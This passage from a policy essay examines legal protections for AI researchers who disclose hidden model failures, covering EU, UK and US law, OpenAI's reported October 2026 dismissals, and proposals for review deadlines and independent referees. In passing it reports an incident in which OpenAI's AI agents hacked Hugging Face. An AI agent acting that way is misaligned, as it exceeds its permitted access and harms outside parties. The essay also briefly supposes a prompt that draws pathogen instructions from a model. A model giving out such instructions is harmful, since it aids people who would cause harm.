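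A researcher in Paris would have more options. Since August 2026 the EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. That Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limitations. A lab that knew about the hidden failures and left them out of the documentation may have broken this rule. The researcher could report the omission to the authorities, who normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. If they took no appropriate action, the researcher could go public.

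The directive also allows a researcher to publish immediately in some circumstances, including when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, when reporting to the authority would risk retaliation, or when the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. The researcher may disclose even trade secrets, but must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Readers need the general finding and some measurements to see what the lab left out. They don't need the training recipe, so the lab could still object to its publication.

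In London the researcher would rely on section 43G of the Employment Rights Act. The information must tend to show one of the listed wrongs. The fault in hospital equipment qualifies as a danger to health, but the fault in spreadsheets qualifies only if someone has broken a legal duty, perhaps one against misleading customers. The researcher must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. Raising the problem with the employer first is one way to satisfy the section's other conditions. Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including how serious the problem is and what the employer did about it.

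Section 43J then voids any contract term that would prevent the disclosure. It would void the lifetime ban on criticising Google to the extent that the ban stopped a DeepMind researcher from making such a disclosure. But the researcher has to judge what is reasonable before publishing, and a tribunal will decide only afterwards whether that judgement was right. A British researcher can therefore publish more than a Californian can, but with less certainty about the limit.

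### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

A researcher might also share a finding with an outside safety organisation, which is neither an authority nor the general public. On October 1, 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with such an organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals. It said the researchers had gone "outside established company procedures", and that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

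The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the hack, and Korbak was their technical contact. The three published a joint letter on October 8. The table gives their separate accounts, taken from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026).

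| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

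OpenAI denies that it punished the three employees for speaking about safety. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader also strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

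The public doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether the recipient already had permission to see it. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, and METR declined to comment. If Korbak told METR only what its investigation required, OpenAI fired him for doing his job. If somebody passed on training recipes that had nothing to do with the hack, almost any employer would have fired them. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe sensitive information in public, but they don't explain why it gave Korbak nothing in writing.

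OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in similar circumstances in April 2024, over an alleged leak. He later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. According to the 2024 post *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, he said the company told him that a separate memo about security was the reason it fired him rather than just warning him. The post's author had seen no denial.

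Most of the laws in the table would give little protection to an employee who sent a safety finding to METR without permission. METR is not a government official, so the US immunity would apply only if METR were going to pass the information to one. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients. Under the EU directive, a private message to METR is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. Britain's section 43G suits the situation best because it doesn't limit who may receive the information. The recipient's identity is one factor in whether the disclosure was reasonable, so telling an expert organisation that keeps secrets should be easier to justify than telling a newspaper.

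So a researcher in California who wants legal protection has to tell an official, who may know much less about AI than METR's staff. The official may be the right person to decide whether to sue the lab, but METR is better able to judge whether the researcher's test is sound.

An employee who stays within the law may still find it hard to prove why the company fired them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, once covered employees show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

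### A deadline for the lab's review

Labs and legislators can also choose something between a sealed report and an unrestricted paper. One option is to give the lab a fixed time to review a draft, after which the researcher may publish even if the lab hasn't answered. Under xAI's agreement, by contrast, an employee must stay silent without express permission, so the company can block a paper by ignoring it.

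Limits on how long publication can be delayed already exist elsewhere. Universities commonly let a company that funds a study delay the paper for one to three months so that it can apply for patents and remove its confidential information. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court gave the CIA 30 days to review a former officer's writing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details. Since 2025 it has also announced each discovery within about a week, without describing the flaw. It would be awkward for Google to argue that it couldn't meet a similar deadline itself.

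The right length for the review depends on how fast users lose money. If the hidden failures cost them $500,000 a month for the ten months until the lab replaces the model, they lose $5 million in all. A paper published after 30 days can still save them $4.5 million, compared with $3.5 million after three months and only $2 million after six. A lab that repairs the model during the review stops the losses early and makes the paper less embarrassing, but it has less reason to hurry if there is no deadline.

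### Removing trade secrets and nothing else

If the only rule were a deadline, the recipe would eventually be published too, so the lab needs a right to remove trade secrets. It could delete the recipe from the draft and blur any chart that revealed it, but it would have to leave in the finding, the failure rates and the author's opinion. Other labs would have to work out the cause for themselves.

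This rule is too permissive for dangerous findings. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen would help criminals more than competitors, so it may not be a trade secret. A sensible rule would let reviewers remove such details too. Labs could easily abuse that power by calling every embarrassing result dangerous, as Oregon's drug manufacturers may have claimed too many trade secrets.

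### An independent referee

Somebody other than the lab should therefore settle disputes over what to remove. A referee could read the whole draft in confidence, as METR's staff read internal records, and approve or reject each deletion. The referee could also decide whether a finding matters enough to outsiders to justify publication.

The referee wouldn't need to be right every time. Suppose a lab is keeping 100 findings private. Ten would each produce a net gain of $3 million if published, as in the earlier example, and the other 90 would each cause a net loss of $1 million. The table assumes that the researchers want to publish all 100 and that the referee is equally accurate about both kinds of finding.

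| Rule | Valuable findings published | Other findings published | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab decides | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Researchers publish everything | 10 | 90 | −$60 million |
| Referee who is right 90% of the time | 9 | 9 | +$18 million |
| Referee who is right 75% of the time | 7.5 | 22.5 | $0 |

With these numbers, a referee does better than silence if they judge more than three-quarters of the findings correctly. An expert with access to the model could probably do that, but an official with no technical staff might not. Deciding whether a passage contains a trade secret should also be easier than guessing the value of a whole paper, so referees would make fewer mistakes if legislators defined the permitted subjects in advance and left referees to decide only what to delete.

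The referee also has to be independent. A firm that depends on the lab for work has a conflict of interest, as an outside evaluator does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. These auditors will know the models well enough to act as referees, but they would have the same conflict of interest unless someone other than the lab appointed them. Saunders suggested sending concerns to a government body that has technical expertise but no regulatory power. He wanted such reports to go to the whole board and the relevant regulator at the same time, so that no single recipient could bury them. As a bad example, he gave a phone line to one director, who can tell which employee is calling.

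A referee could help even a researcher who never publishes. If OpenAI's staff had been able to ask a referee whether they could share a particular record with METR, the answer would be on file, and the company and its former employees would have less to argue about.

The three arrangements work best together. The lab could have 30 days to mark passages for deletion in the draft on hidden failures, and the referee another 30 to decide which deletions to accept. Users would learn of the fault after two months, by which time they would have lost $1 million of the $5 million, and the recipe would stay secret. The lab would also have to promise not to punish the researcher for a paper the referee had approved, because otherwise it could fire the researcher once the paper appeared.
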